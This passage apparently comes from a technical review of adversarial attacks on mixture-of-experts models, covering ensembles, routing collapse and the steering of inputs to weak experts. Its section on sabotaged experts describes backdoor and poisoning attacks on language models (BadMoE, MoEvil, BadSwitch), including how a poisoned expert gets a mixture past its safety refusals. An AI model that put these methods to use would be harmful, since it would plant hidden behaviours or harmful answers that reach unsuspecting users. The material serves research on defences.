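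Choosing a classifier at random seemed more promising. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) proved, under its assumptions, that a random mixture of classifiers can outperform any fixed one. Its method pairs an adversarially trained model with a second model trained on attacks against the first. The pair had 61.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against a version of PGD that follows the gradient of the pair's average loss, compared with 45.7% for the first model alone.

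Dbouk and Shanbhag showed in 2022 that this test was unsound. If the two models are vulnerable in different directions, the average gradient can point between those directions, towards a change that fools neither model. Their attack, ARC, works through the models one at a time and keeps a step only if it doesn't raise the ensemble's expected accuracy. It cut the pair's robust accuracy to 40.7%, below that of the single model. They found the same reversal with five network designs and on four datasets.

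Most of this result comes from how often the system drew the weak member. It drew the second model about one time in ten, and an attacker could fool that model on practically every input. So even on the 45.7% of inputs where the first model withstood the attack, the pair was right only about nine times in ten, which gives 41.1% overall.

ARC also defeated three models trained with DVERGE, a method that gives ensemble members different weaknesses. Each model withstood about 87% of the changes that PGD had found against the others, but none of the changes found against itself. When each model was equally likely to be drawn, accuracy was 43.4% under the older test and 14.9% under ARC. Under ARC, an average of about 2.6 of the three models were therefore wrong on the same altered image. Changes that fool several models at once can exist even when changes aimed at one model rarely fool the others.

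The 2023 paper by Dbouk and Shanbhag gives an exact condition for a random choice between two models to beat the better one. The share of inputs on which the attacker can fool each model separately, but not both with the same change, must exceed the difference between the models' failure rates. In the worked example, pairing expert 1 with expert 3 can't help, because their failure rates differ by 50 percentage points and the share can't exceed 10%. Pairing the two good experts could halve the failure rate to 5% if no change ever fooled both.

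Their experiments included a five-model ensemble whose last member had a robust accuracy of 33.4%, compared with 46.2% for the first. The best probabilities for choosing a member excluded the weak one, which raised robust accuracy from 48.05% to 48.91%. They also devised a training method for randomized ensembles. With five small networks, it reached 47.35% on CIFAR-10, compared with 41.99% for a single network, while still running only one network per input. So random choice can help when the members are about equally robust.

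Later work found that the rule for combining answers can make an ensemble look stronger than it is. A defence called Ensemble Everything Everywhere takes predictions from several layers of one network, rescales them and uses the third-highest score for each class, so that one overconfident layer can't decide the answer. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, replaced this rule with a plain average, attacked the simplified model and fed the resulting images to the real one. With further refinements, this reduced robust accuracy on 100 CIFAR-10 images from 62% under AutoAttack to 11%. An earlier version of their evaluation had reported accuracy near zero, but *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) pointed out that a bug had let the changes to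 the images exceed the allowed limit.

Results for ordinary ensembles are mixed. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026), a review of network intrusion detection systems, cites one study in which ensembles were more robust than single models and another in which they were not.

Some ensembles also learn how much weight to give each member on each input, which gives them the same weakness as a gate. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, combine several text classifiers this way. They alternate between training the classifiers and training the weighting network, both on adversarial inputs. They use separate data for each because a weighting network trained on the classifiers' training data may misidentify which of them are robust.

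### Where the comparison breaks down

The worked example assumes that steering uses none of the attacker's budget, but a single change has to both steer the input and cause the error. Suppose the budget limits the straight-line length of the change, the gate and the expert are both roughly linear near the input, and the direction that steers is perpendicular to the direction that causes the error. By Pythagoras, an attacker who uses 60% of the budget on steering has 80% left for the error, and one who uses 95% has 31% left. More is left if the directions partly coincide, because the same change then serves both purposes, and less is left if they conflict.

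If the smaller remaining budget reduced expert 3's failure rate from 60% to 40%, the mixture's rate would fall from 45% to 31%. It would stay above the 20% maximum for voting as long as expert 3 failed on more than about 24% of the steered inputs. Sometimes expert 3 would misclassify even the original input, so the attacker can use the whole budget for steering.

A designer can deliberately make fooling the gate conflict with fooling the expert behind it. *Perturbation type categorization for multiple adversarial perturbation robustness* (Maini, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that first identifies the type of attack and then passes the input to a classifier trained against that type. The paper proves that the attacker faces a trade-off between fooling the selector and fooling the classifier. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the system beat earlier defences based on adversarial training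 by more than 5% against a combination of three attack types. An ordinary gate learns to divide inputs by whatever helps its accuracy, so we have no reason to expect the same protection from it.

The experts in a mixture are also less separate than the models in an ensemble. They are trained together on one training set, and in a deep network they share all the layers before and after their own. A change that corrupts the output of the earlier layers can give every expert a bad input. All the experts may then fail, and steering the input to the weakest one gains the attacker little. An expert inside a deep network also doesn't produce a label that can be marked right or wrong, so its failure rate depends on the rest of the network, including the experts in other layers. If a network has three mixture layers, each of which has three experts and runs one per input, an input can take 27 different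 paths, and an expert may be weak on only some of them.

Specialisation makes the comparison harder still, because an expert behind a gate may be weak only on inputs that it never normally receives. In a majority vote, expert 3 would vote on every input, so ordinary testing would expose its errors. If, behind a gate, it fails on 10% of the attacked inputs that the gate usually sends it and on 60.5% of the rest, its average is still 60%, but the mixture's failure rate with unchanged routing is now exactly 10%, and expert 3's weakness has no effect on it. This problem is separate from the small number of test inputs that reach such an expert.

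The attacker, however, can't send expert 3 just any input. The inputs easiest to steer there probably resemble the ones expert 3 normally handles, and it may be fairly good at those. If the attacker can steer 70% of inputs and expert 3 fails on 60%, both could be true of anywhere from 30% to 60% of inputs. Adding the 3% from inputs that stay with the good experts gives a failure rate between 33% and 63%. To narrow this range, a tester has to measure reachability and failure on the same altered inputs.

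## How experts come to be weak

The worked example in the previous section assumed that expert 3 failed far more often than the other two. Experts can become this unequal during ordinary training or because an attacker has tampered with one of them.

### Neglect and routing collapse

Which experts are neglected depends at first on chance. A new gate has random weights, so some experts score higher than others before training starts, and the first random batches of data add to the differences. With top-k routing, only the selected experts contribute to the output, so only they receive a training signal. As a selected expert improves, giving it more weight reduces the model's error, so training also raises its gate score. The gate then selects it more often, which gives it more training. Pavlitska and colleagues note that an expert whose initial scores are too low on every input may receive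 no training signal at all.

A small lead can grow quickly. In a soft gate with two experts, the lead of 0.2 from the earlier examples gives weights of 55% and 45%. If each round of training doubled the lead, the weights would be 83% and 17% after three rounds, and 99.8% and 0.2% after five.

He, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning*, put the neglected expert's disadvantage into a formula. If the gate selects expert $i$ for a share $p_i$ of the training inputs, the average gradient for that expert's parameters $\theta_i$ is

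$$\nabla_{\theta_i} \mathcal{L} = p_i \; \mathbb{E}\left[\, Z_i(x) \mid \text{the gate selects expert } i \,\right]$$

where $Z_i(x)$ is the gradient from a single input that the expert handles. Over $T$ inputs, the expert gets about $T p_i$ updates. With a million training inputs, an expert that handles 12.5% of them learns from 125,000, while one that handles 0.1% learns from 1,000. The formula treats the share as fixed. In practice a neglected expert's share keeps shrinking as the others improve.

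The end state is routing collapse, in which the gate sends nearly everything to a few experts and the others stop learning. According to *Sparsely-gated Mixture-of-Expert Layers for CNN Interpretability* (2022), the gate's weights for the neglected experts can stay at or near zero permanently, which leaves the model stuck in a poor solution. An early remedy was a hard limit that temporarily blocked any expert that had already received too much weight. Shazeer and colleagues proposed a gentler one, the importance loss, which penalises differences between the experts' total weights. They also pointed out that experts with equal totals can still be trained on very different numbers of inputs. For example, under top-2 routing, an expert that receives 12 inputs at a weight of 0.9 has the same total, 10.8, as one that receives 108 inputs at a weight of 0.1.

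Experts that go unused early in training can come into use later. *GatePro* (2025) reports that in layer 14 of a language model with 128 experts per layer, the number of unused experts fell from 128 to 20 early in training. This took about 3,000 steps, or 1,500 with a method that makes experts compete for selection. But finished models still contain experts that hardly ever run. *PRIME* (2026) classifies 24.5% of the experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B as "near-zero usage" in the text sample it measured.

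Adversarial training doesn't fix neglected experts, because it improves only the experts that the gate selects for the altered inputs. If PGD alters a training image without moving it across a routing boundary, training makes the current expert more robust and leaves the expert on the other side unchanged. PGD might expose that other expert's weakness by crossing the boundary, but the gradient contains no information about the weakness until the input crosses. A later attack that does cross can send an input to an expert with almost no adversarial training, which is how Zhang and colleagues explain the sudden drops in accuracy in their training run.

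### A collapsed gate with robust experts behind it

Pavlitska and colleagues studied neglect and robustness together. They put mixture layers into ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, two standard image classifiers, and trained them on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Depending on the model, each expert was either a single convolutional layer or a whole residual block, a short stack of layers with a shortcut that adds the block's input to its output. They trained the models both normally and on adversarial examples generated with seven-step PGD, then attacked them with 20-step PGD and AutoPGD, a component of AutoAttack.

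The study compares two main balancing objectives. The entropy loss uses $P_i$, expert $i$'s average share of the gate's weight over a batch of images:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{entropy}} = \sum_i P_i \ln P_i$$

With four experts and equal shares, the entropy loss is −1.39. If one expert has 97% and the others 1% each, it is −0.17, so minimising the loss favours equal use. The switch loss, from the Switch Transformer language model, penalises the difference between the actual distribution of inputs over the experts and an even one. Pavlitska and colleagues say both that it allows sharper gate decisions than the entropy loss and that it enforces softer ones, so it isn't clear from their account why the two losses behaved so differently.

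In models with eight experts, the switch loss failed to prevent collapse, and the gate sent most images to a single expert after both normal and adversarial training. The entropy loss kept several experts active. With four experts, it also gave higher robust accuracy than the switch loss in nearly every configuration, and the best models combined it with top-2 routing. The mixtures were clearly more robust than an ordinary ResNet only after adversarial training.

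Pavlitska and colleagues then varied the number of experts in ResNet-18 from 1 to 32. Among the adversarially trained models, robust accuracy rose up to eight experts and then declined. They suspect that with more experts, each one received too few inputs to train well.

They then switched off the gate and had each expert in turn classify every test image. After normal training with the switch loss, at least one expert did as well as the full model, as one would expect if the gate used only that expert. With the entropy loss, no single expert matched the full model on ordinary images. Each expert had to classify images that the gate would normally have sent to other experts.

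In the adversarially trained models with the switch loss, a group of single experts beat the full gated model under attack in three of the five model sizes. Their robust accuracy was roughly 25% in the models with 4 and 16 experts and roughly 22% in the model with 32, up to 7.5 percentage points above an ordinary ResNet-18. On unaltered images, the gated model was more accurate than the single experts, but the difference was clear only with 32 experts.

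Pavlitska and colleagues suggest that the collapse concentrated adversarial training on a few experts and so made them robust. This can't be the full explanation, because if the gate almost always selected those experts, the full model would be about as robust as they are. Perhaps the attack on the full model moved images away from the robust experts, which an attack on a single fixed expert can't do. Or perhaps the gate seldom used some of the robust experts. A seldom-used expert could still be robust, because a residual block with little training still passes on its input through the shortcut, and the rest of the network may do most of the processing.

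The published results aren't enough to choose between these explanations. The study reports each expert's selection rate only for the models with eight experts, none of which is among the three models with robust groups. It therefore shows that a gate can fail to use a model's most robust experts, but not that the neglected experts are the fragile ones.

How much accuracy is lost without balancing also depends on the network. In *Design and Behavior of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Layers in CNN-based Semantic Segmentation*, Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues (2026) added mixture layers to six networks that label every pixel of a street scene. They scored each network by the overlap between predicted and true regions. With top-2 routing, U-Net scored 57.02% without a balancing loss and 67.21% with the importance loss. ENet scored 55.72% without a balancing loss and 55.70% with the best of the three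 they tried. These scores are for unaltered images, so they measure ordinary accuracy, not robustness.

### Three meanings of "weak"

An expert can be weak because it is undertrained, competent only in its own domain, or faulty. An undertrained expert has had too few examples to learn much, so it will probably do badly on any input it receives. An expert trained on plenty of clean examples can still be undertrained on adversarial ones if it has seen almost none.

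The bird expert from the first section, which fails on trucks, has narrow competence. An attacker can exploit it only with pictures close enough to the routing boundary to reach it but different enough from its usual inputs to make it fail. The experts that Pavlitska and colleagues trained with the entropy loss seem to be narrow too, since each did worse alone than the whole model.

A faulty expert has had enough training but still makes systematic errors on certain inputs, for example because its training data contained wrong labels or because someone planted a hidden behaviour in it. It may pass every ordinary test in its own domain, and its share of the traffic and average accuracy may look normal.

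### Whether rare use predicts weakness

Experts that the gate rarely uses get less training, which suggests that they should be the weak ones. The evidence is mixed, and most of it comes from work on shrinking language models by deleting experts. In its review of earlier work, *FN-Prune* (2026) reports that how often the gate selects an expert is a fairly good predictor of the damage from removing it, as long as not too many are removed. But when Haoze He and colleagues deleted the least-used quarter of the experts in two open language models, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, performance fell by more than 10%. They conclude that rarely used experts hold knowledge that the others lack.

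Both results concern an expert's value on ordinary inputs, whereas an attacker cares about its performance on the inputs steered to it. In a classifier with one mixture layer that runs one expert per input, deleting an expert that handles 0.1% of inputs can change at most 0.1% of the answers, even if that expert is the best in the model at its job. Conversely, an expert that is essential for rare inputs may perform very badly on an attacker's inputs.

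An expert that is rarely used on one dataset can also be heavily used on another. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *BadMoE*, picked two experts in OLMoE that the gate selected for only 4.5% and 9.9% of the tokens (words or parts of words) in a set of general instructions. On a set of dialogues to summarise, the gate selected the same two experts for 72% and 55% of the tokens, more than any others in their layer.

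Low use throughout training is therefore a reason to suspect that an expert is undertrained. Low use on one test set is much weaker evidence. A low gate score for a single input, which the video attack in the first section relies on, is weaker still. None of these measures can replace counting how often the expert errs on the inputs an attacker can send to it.

### Sabotaged experts

A saboteur can create a weak expert instead of searching for one. The usual method is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular word, phrase or pattern, called the trigger. In a mixture of experts, the trigger can both send the input to the altered expert and set off the hidden behaviour there.

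Qingyue Wang and colleagues' BadMoE attack puts a backdoor in experts that the model rarely uses for a chosen task. The attacker downloads an open model, alters it and uploads it again as an apparently harmless version. The attacker has full access to the weights before release but none afterwards, so the model's own gate has to route the trigger to the altered experts. The researchers tested the attack on Mixtral, OLMoE and DeepSeek-MoE, putting the trigger in 1% of the examples they used to alter each model. In one task, the trigger was meant to make the model insult the user, and it succeeded in 97.8% of cases on Mixtral, 100% on OLMoE and 98.8% on DeepSeek-MoE. The success rate was lower when the task was to classify emotions, at 61.6% on Mixtral. Without the trigger, the altered models did about as well as cleanly trained ones.

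Choosing rarely used experts helped, but the attack didn't depend on it. On Mixtral, the insult appeared in 97.8% of cases with the least-used experts and 84.5% with the most-used ones, while in news classification the most-used experts worked slightly better. When Wang and colleagues restored the original weights of the two altered experts, the attack failed on all 200 triggered inputs. Forcing 200 inputs without the trigger through the altered experts produced no planted responses, so these experts are faulty only when the trigger is present.

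The next table gives results for some of the defences they tried on Mixtral in the insult task. Helpfulness is another language model's rating of ordinary answers, from 1 to 10.

| Defence | Attack success | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 5.89 |
| Further training on clean data | 98.5% | 5.96 |
| Filtering unusual words out of the input | 96.0% | 5.08 |
| Pruning individual weights | 85.5% | 5.50 |
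| CROW, a defence designed for ordinary language models | 81.5% | 5.31 |
| Rerouting inputs away from the two least-used experts per layer | 18.0% | 5.30 |
| Deleting all experts below a usage threshold | 0% | 3.27 |

The threshold for deletion was 0.25, which is the average usage in a model that runs two of its eight experts. The defence removed every expert with below-average use, so the large loss of helpfulness isn't surprising. Rerouting was more selective. On OLMoE, it avoided 8 of 64 experts per layer and cut the attack's success rate to 0.5%, though helpfulness fell from 5.43 to 4.47.

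Wang and colleagues also considered a defender who has a trusted copy of the original model. This defender could find the two altered experts by comparing the models, but often couldn't tell sabotage from harmless fine-tuning. The best signal, a change in the size of the experts' outputs, caught 55% of the test cases with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

In *MOEVIL* (2025), by Kim, Na and colleagues, the attacker has much less access. Some developers build a mixture by collecting finished language models from public sites, using parts of each as an expert and training a new gate to choose among them. The attacker uploads one such model, which is good at mathematics but also answers dangerous requests. The attacker has no influence on the gate's design or training. The attack uses no trigger and aims to make the finished mixture answer harmful requests it should refuse.

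Ordinary poisoning often fails in a mixture of experts because nothing leads the gate to select the poisoned expert. In one baseline attack, the poisoned Llama expert answered 96.73% of harmful requests when it ran alone, but a mixture of that expert and three safe ones answered 0.77%. MoEvil trains the poisoned expert so that the model's internal representations of the opening words of a harmful answer resemble those of the mathematical answers for which the gate normally selects that expert. The gate then tends to select it for harmful answers too. This raised the share of harmful answers from 0.58% to 79.42% in a mixture of Llama models and from 2.50% to 64.04% in a mixture of Qwen models. With six experts instead of four, the Llama figure was still 54.62%.

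Load balancing made this attack stronger, raising the share of harmful answers from 65.00% to 79.42%. Without it, the gate relied heavily on a safe expert for programming. A balancing objective keeps experts in use whether or not they handle inputs well. The share of harmful answers was lowest, at 32.88%, when the gate picked one expert at random according to its weights.

Kim and colleagues tested a defence that applies the attack's method to a safe expert, training it to attract harmful requests and refuse them. This reduced the share of harmful answers to 29.81%, but it assumes that the developer knows how the attack works. They also tried safety training on the finished mixture. Adjusting only the gate worked against one poisoned expert but was largely ineffective against several, because it left the harmful experts unchanged. Adjusting some of the experts' layers as well greatly reduced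 the harm from two or three poisoned experts, but required training 3,512 times as many parameters.

*Who Speaks for the Trigger?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents BadSwitch, an attack that ties the trigger to a route through the model. The attacker controls the training data and the fine-tuning, and half of the training examples contain the trigger. The attack selects the experts whose training signal responds most strongly to the trigger, however often the model uses them, and restricts triggered inputs to those experts. Across three models, triggered inputs produced the planted answer 90.39% to 100% of the time in classification tasks and 52.85% to 100% of the time in text generation. The side effects varied, and on news classification the altered Qwen model's accuracy without the trigger was 75.00%, compared with 88.89% for the original.

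Zhao and colleagues tested two defences on the smallest of the models, Switch Transformer. After a filter removed suspicious words from the input, the attack still succeeded in 65.00% to 94.07% of cases, depending on the task. After the model was retrained on clean data, the attack succeeded in 68.13% to 92.57% of cases.

These results depend on a special routing rule that must recognise triggered inputs while the model is running. An attacker who only publishes weights can't count on the user to run that rule. When Wang and colleagues tested an adapted version of BadSwitch with the models' ordinary gates, it succeeded in at most 15.7% of cases on any task.

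An attacker could avoid this dependence by retraining the gate. *Trigger the Straggler* (2026) describes such an attack, in which the poisoned gate sends inputs containing a trigger to chosen experts and routes all other inputs as before. The attack aims to concentrate work on those experts, so they don't have to be weak.

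## Attacks that steer an input to a chosen expert

A weak expert is useful to an attacker only if the gate selects it. An attacker who can change only the input usually searches for a suitable change the way PGD does. Steering attacks differ from ordinary ones mainly in the loss the attacker tries to raise.

### Building up the loss

Let $F(x)$ be the model's output, $f_i(x)$ the output of expert $i$, and $p_i(x)$ the gate's softmax weight for that expert. The correct label is $y$, the gate selects expert $s$ for the original input, and the attacker wants it to select expert $t$. Every change $\delta$ to the input must stay within the budget.

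An ordinary attack raises the error of the whole model:

$$L_{\text{model}} = \ell(F(x+\delta),\, y)$$

Nothing in this loss refers to the gate, so any switch of experts happens by accident. To disturb the gate alone, the attacker can lower the weight of the expert it selected originally:

$$L_{\text{gate}} = -\log p_s(x+\delta)$$

This loss rises no matter which other expert gains the weight. Zhang and colleagues define an attack on the gate slightly differently. During the search, they give the altered input to the gate and the original input to the experts, so the error can rise only through the routing weights. Afterwards they give the altered input to both, so accuracy under a gate attack also reflects any harm the change does directly to the experts.

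To pull the gate toward one named expert, the attacker adds a reward for that expert's weight, with $\gamma$ setting its importance:

$$L_{\text{steer}} = -\log p_s(x+\delta) + \gamma \log p_t(x+\delta)$$

Since $\log p_i = z_i - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$, where the $z_i$ are the gate scores, this equals

$$L_{\text{steer}} = \gamma z_t - z_s + (1-\gamma) \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

With $\gamma = 1$, only $z_t - z_s$ remains, which is the negative of the gate margin. The attack then closes the gap between the two experts' scores.

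Steering doesn't guarantee a wrong answer, so the attacker can combine it with the error of the whole model:

$$L_{\text{joint}} = \ell(F(x+\delta),\, y) + \gamma' L_{\text{steer}}$$

With a gate that runs one expert, the error term in this loss depends on expert $s$ until the gate switches. Some of the early steps may go into fooling an expert that the attacker is about to leave. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, avoid this by using the target expert's own error from the start:

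$$L_{\text{target}} = \ell(f_t(x+\delta),\, y) + \lambda\, r_t(x+\delta)$$

Here $r_t$ rises as the gate gets closer to selecting expert $t$. A white-box attacker can compute $f_t$ whether or not the gate selects expert $t$. The disadvantage is that the attack achieves nothing if the gate never switches, whereas optimizing the joint loss may still fool the original expert.

In both cases, if the steering weight is too small, the attacker may find a change that would fool the target expert but does not route the input there. If the weight is too large, the input reaches the target expert, which classifies it correctly. A steering term can also keep rising after the target has the highest router score, when a larger lead no longer helps. An attacker could replace it with $\min(0,\, z_t - \max_{j \ne t} z_j)$, which stops rising once the target leads, so the remaining steps can go toward causing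 the error.

### Why the attacks use gate scores

A hard gate selects the same expert until the input crosses a routing boundary. In the truck example from the first section, expert 1 leads expert 2 by 0.2. Halving that lead brings the attacker much closer to a switch, but the gate still selects expert 1. The selection therefore has zero gradient everywhere except at the boundary, where the output jumps and the gradient is undefined.

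Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, give the exact formula for a top-k gate that applies the softmax to the selected scores only. If $C$ is the model's loss, $S$ the set of selected experts, $g_j$ the weight of expert $j$ and $h$ the layer's output, then

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial z_j} = \mathbf{1}[j \in S]\; g_j\; \nabla_h C \cdot \big(f_j(x) - h\big)$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[j \in S]$ is zero for every unselected expert, so those experts' scores receive no gradient. Yoon and colleagues use the formula to explain how gates learn, but the missing gradient also hinders an attacker who relies on it. When k = 1, the layer's output is the selected expert's output, so $f_j(x) - h$ is zero and the selected expert's score receives no gradient either.

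Some gates apply the softmax to all the scores before selecting an expert $s$, so the output is $p_s f_s$. Raising another expert's score then shrinks the output, so the output has a gradient with respect to that score. But this gradient depends only on $f_s$, not on the other expert's output. If the experts output class scores, the shrinking doesn't change the predicted class, because it multiplies all the class scores by the same positive number.

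Gate scores change continuously with the input, and this is why $L_{\text{gate}}$ and $L_{\text{steer}}$ use them. Another way round the obstacle is to replace the hard gate with a soft one during the search and then test the altered input on the real model. The gradient for each score becomes

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial z_j} = p_j\,(f_j - F)$$

In the truck example, the soft gate gives "truck" a probability of 0.57. Raising expert 2's score lowers that probability at a rate of 0.15 per unit, compared with 0.015 for expert 3. The soft gate therefore directs the search to expert 2, which is close to being selected and gives the lower probability for "truck". But an expert with a tiny weight contributes almost nothing to the gradient, however badly it would classify the input.

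Zhang and colleagues tried this substitution on their CIFAR-10 mixtures. Under PGD, robust accuracy fell from 52.54% to 46.02% for the undefended model and from 53.74% to 51.03% for the adversarially trained one. Softening the gate helped the attack, but other obstacles must have remained, because AutoAttack had already lowered the undefended model's robust accuracy to 14.25%.

### The attack on video classifiers

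The most detailed test of steering is a video study by Wang and colleagues (ICLR 2026). They used UCF-101, a dataset of video clips showing 101 kinds of human action. Their model has four experts, each a complete 3D ResNet-18 video classifier, and a small gate network that selects one expert per clip. After adversarial training, the model classified 49.78% of unaltered clips correctly.

Their weakest gate attack, PGD-R, uses PGD to push the gate's output away from its original value. Their stronger attacks add a sensitivity term to the loss and vary the step size between frames. The sensitivity term is

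$$\frac{\text{MSE}\big(g(x),\, g(x+\delta)\big)}{\text{MSE}(x,\, x+\delta)}$$

where MSE is the mean squared difference and $g$ is the part under attack: the gate, an expert or the whole model. It estimates the square of the local Lipschitz constant, so raising it moves the clip in directions where the output changes fastest. Once most pixel values have changed by the full 8/255, the denominator stays near 0.001 and the term mainly pushes the output further from its original value.

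The step size depends on a running total of gradient sizes, $V_u$, which the attack carries from one frame $u$ to the next:

$$V_{u+1} = \beta V_u + \|\nabla_{x_u} L\|_2, \qquad \alpha_u = \frac{\alpha\,\epsilon}{1 + \log\big(1 + \sqrt{V_u}\big)}$$

A frame with a total of zero gets the full step $\alpha\epsilon$. A frame with a total of 1 gets 59% of that step, and a frame with a total of 100 gets 29%. The adjustment smooths out differences between frames but doesn't change the budget, which is the same for every frame.

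Wang and colleagues call the gate attack with these two additions TLA-R. TLGA-R also steers the clip to the expert that the gate gave the lowest weight on the original clip. The joint attacks, J-TLA and J-TLGA, combine a gate loss with the error of the whole model. J-TLA only drives the clip away from its original expert, while J-TLGA also steers it to the lowest-weighted one. The table gives the accuracy under each attack.

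| Attack | What it targets | 8/255 | 14/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-R | Gate | 42.20% | 39.34% |
| TLA-R | Gate, with sensitivity and timing | 23.52% | 21.65% |
| TLGA-R | Gate, with sensitivity, timing and steering | 18.13% | 15.82% |
| PGD-E | Experts | 31.98% | 22.97% |
| TLA-E | Experts, with sensitivity and timing | 28.11% | 19.89% |
| PGD | Whole model | 22.09% | 14.84% |
| TLA-M | Whole model, with sensitivity and timing | 15.05% | 11.10% |
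| J-TLA | Whole model and gate, with sensitivity and timing | 7.03% | 4.73% |
| J-TLGA | The same, with steering | 4.95% | 2.54% |

At a budget of 8/255, TLGA-R lowered accuracy more than ordinary PGD on the whole model, although its loss contains no term for the correct label. Raising the budget to 14/255 lowered accuracy by only another 2.3 percentage points under TLGA-R, compared with 7.3 under PGD. One would expect this if TLGA-R had already moved most of the clips it could to a new expert, since nothing in its loss uses the extra budget to fool that expert.

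The joint attacks do use it, and they reduced accuracy far more than any attack on one component. They also worked against mixtures with other defences. Wang and colleagues trained one mixture with OUDefend, which tries to restore altered clips, and another with AAT, an adaptive form of adversarial training. At 8/255, the OUDefend model's accuracy was 15.16% under PGD and 2.64% under J-TLGA, while the AAT model's was 23.08% and 0%. Their paper also proposes a training method, covered in a later section, that resisted these attacks much better.

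### How much of the damage comes from steering

Most of the accuracy loss came from parts of the attacks other than steering. In the gate attack at a budget of 8/255, the sensitivity and timing changes lowered accuracy by 18.7 percentage points, and steering lowered it by a further 5.4. In the joint attack on the whole model, the same two changes lowered accuracy by 7.0 points, disturbing the gate lowered it by another 8.0, and steering lowered it by another 2.1. Across the four budgets that Wang and colleagues tested, steering contributed 5.4 to 5.8 points to the gate attack and 2.1 to 3.4 points to the joint attack.

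These differences slightly understate the effect of steering, because it was added last, when few correct answers remained. Nearly all the published percentages are multiples of 1/910, which suggests a test set of 910 clips. If so, J-TLA left 64 clips correct and J-TLGA left 45. Steering removed about 30% of the remaining correct answers in the joint attack, compared with 23% in the gate attack. Nobody has published the result of adding steering to plain PGD, without the sensitivity and timing changes, so its effect alone is unknown.

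A second evaluation in the same paper shows that this breakdown is uncertain. It tested an adversarially trained mixture of the same kind, with a clean accuracy of 49.23%. At 8/255, accuracy fell to 19.23% under PGD, 18.90% under TLA-M and 6.15% under J-TLGA. The joint attack again had a large advantage over PGD, but the sensitivity and timing changes lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points more than PGD, compared with 7.0 in the first evaluation. Steering's contribution to the joint attack can't be estimated separately because the second evaluation doesn't include J-TLA. The J-TLGA results from the two evaluations differ by 1.2 points, which is more than half of steering's measured contribution.

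The attacks in the same evaluation appear to miss some errors they could cause. Under TLGA-R, accuracy rose from 16.15% at a budget of 10/255 to 17.36% at 12/255. A perfect attack would never do worse with a larger budget, because the larger budget still allows every change that the smaller one does. AutoAttack left accuracy at 21.43% at 8/255, higher than PGD did, so a developer who relied on AutoAttack would have greatly overestimated this model's robustness.

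Steering might also help when the target expert is no weaker than the others, because it can strengthen the push on the gate. If the gate gives expert $s$ a weight of 0.999, the slope of $L_{\text{gate}}$ with respect to that expert's score is only −0.001, and the sensitivity term may then dominate the search. The slope of $L_{\text{steer}}$ with $\gamma = 1$ is −1 at any weight. Steering also concentrates the push on one rival, while $L_{\text{gate}}$ divides it among all the rivals in proportion to their weights.

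### Transfer to other video models

Wang and colleagues also altered clips using one mixture and tested them on mixtures with different expert designs. The table shows the remaining accuracy, with J-TLGA before the slash and PGD after it.

| Model used to alter the clips | Tested on 3D ResNet | Tested on SlowFast | Tested on R(2+1)D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D ResNet | 20.15% / 94.80% | 81.79% / 95.00% | 66.90% / 85.61% |
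| SlowFast | 74.00% / 87.89% | 49.09% / 77.56% | 75.91% / 88.48% |
| R(2+1)D | 66.52% / 84.64% | 73.59% / 95.57% | 43.10% / 67.90% |

When the attacked model had a different design from the one used to alter the clips, its accuracy averaged 73% under J-TLGA, 90% under PGD and 89% under Temporal Translation, a method that other researchers designed for transfer between video models. J-TLGA was much more effective when the designs matched, lowering average accuracy to 37%.

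The comparison with PGD probably makes J-TLGA look stronger than it is. PGD left the 3D ResNet mixture it was attacking with 94.80% accuracy, while FGSM, a simpler, single-step attack, left 69.35%. PGD takes repeated steps, which should do more damage than one, so it seems to have failed here. These figures also can't be ordinary accuracies of the adversarially trained mixture in the earlier tests, because that mixture classified only half of unaltered clips correctly.

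The experiment also doesn't show that steering transfers. It doesn't include J-TLA, so the advantage could come entirely from the other terms. An altered clip might also reach a different expert in the second model and fail there for reasons unrelated to steering. Testing this would require recording which expert each transferred clip reached and how that expert did on the unaltered clip.

### Is the lowest-weighted expert the weakest?

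TLGA-R and J-TLGA are based on the assumption that the expert with a clip's lowest gate weight is the most vulnerable for that clip. Wang and colleagues present this as speculation. Their accuracy figures don't test it, because both attacks always steer clips to the lowest-weighted expert and never to another for comparison.

The assumption has some basis, because the experts that a gate selects most often for a kind of input get more training on it. But as Yoon and colleagues point out, training never evaluates how the unselected experts would have performed. An expert's score may be low because the expert performs badly on such inputs or because the gate stopped sending them to it early in training.

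Measurements on language models suggest that gate scores predict an expert's quality poorly, at least among the higher-ranked experts. In *Beyond Routing*, Li (2026) gave all the weight to each of the eight experts selected by OLMoE's gate in turn and measured the model's error. The expert with the highest gate score was the best choice in 17.2% of cases, compared with 12.5% for a random pick. The rank correlation between an expert's score and its usefulness was only 0.030.

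For each token in correct solutions to mathematics problems, Yoon and colleagues compared the set of experts chosen by Qwen3-30B-A3B's gate with 32 random sets of the same size. When the random sets gave the correct token an average probability above 90%, the gate's set was the best of the 33 in 51.9% of cases, though the choice made almost no difference there. When that average was 50% or less, the gate's set was the best in only 0.8% of cases. It gave the correct token an average probability of 40.2%, while the best set gave 60.6%.

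Neither study involved an attack, and both compared experts near the top of the gate's ranking, so an expert at the bottom could still be unusually weak. The image experiments by Pavlitska and colleagues are more relevant because some single experts withstood attacks better than the full gated model did.

Even if the lowest-weighted expert is the weakest, it may be a poor target because it has the largest gap in score to make up. Reaching it will often use more of the budget, although the distance to the boundary also depends on the gate vectors. In the truck example, an attacker following the rule would target expert 3, which trails by 1.7 and gives "truck" a probability of 0.40. Expert 2 trails by 0.2 and gives "truck" a probability of 0.20, so it is easier to reach and more likely to be wrong.

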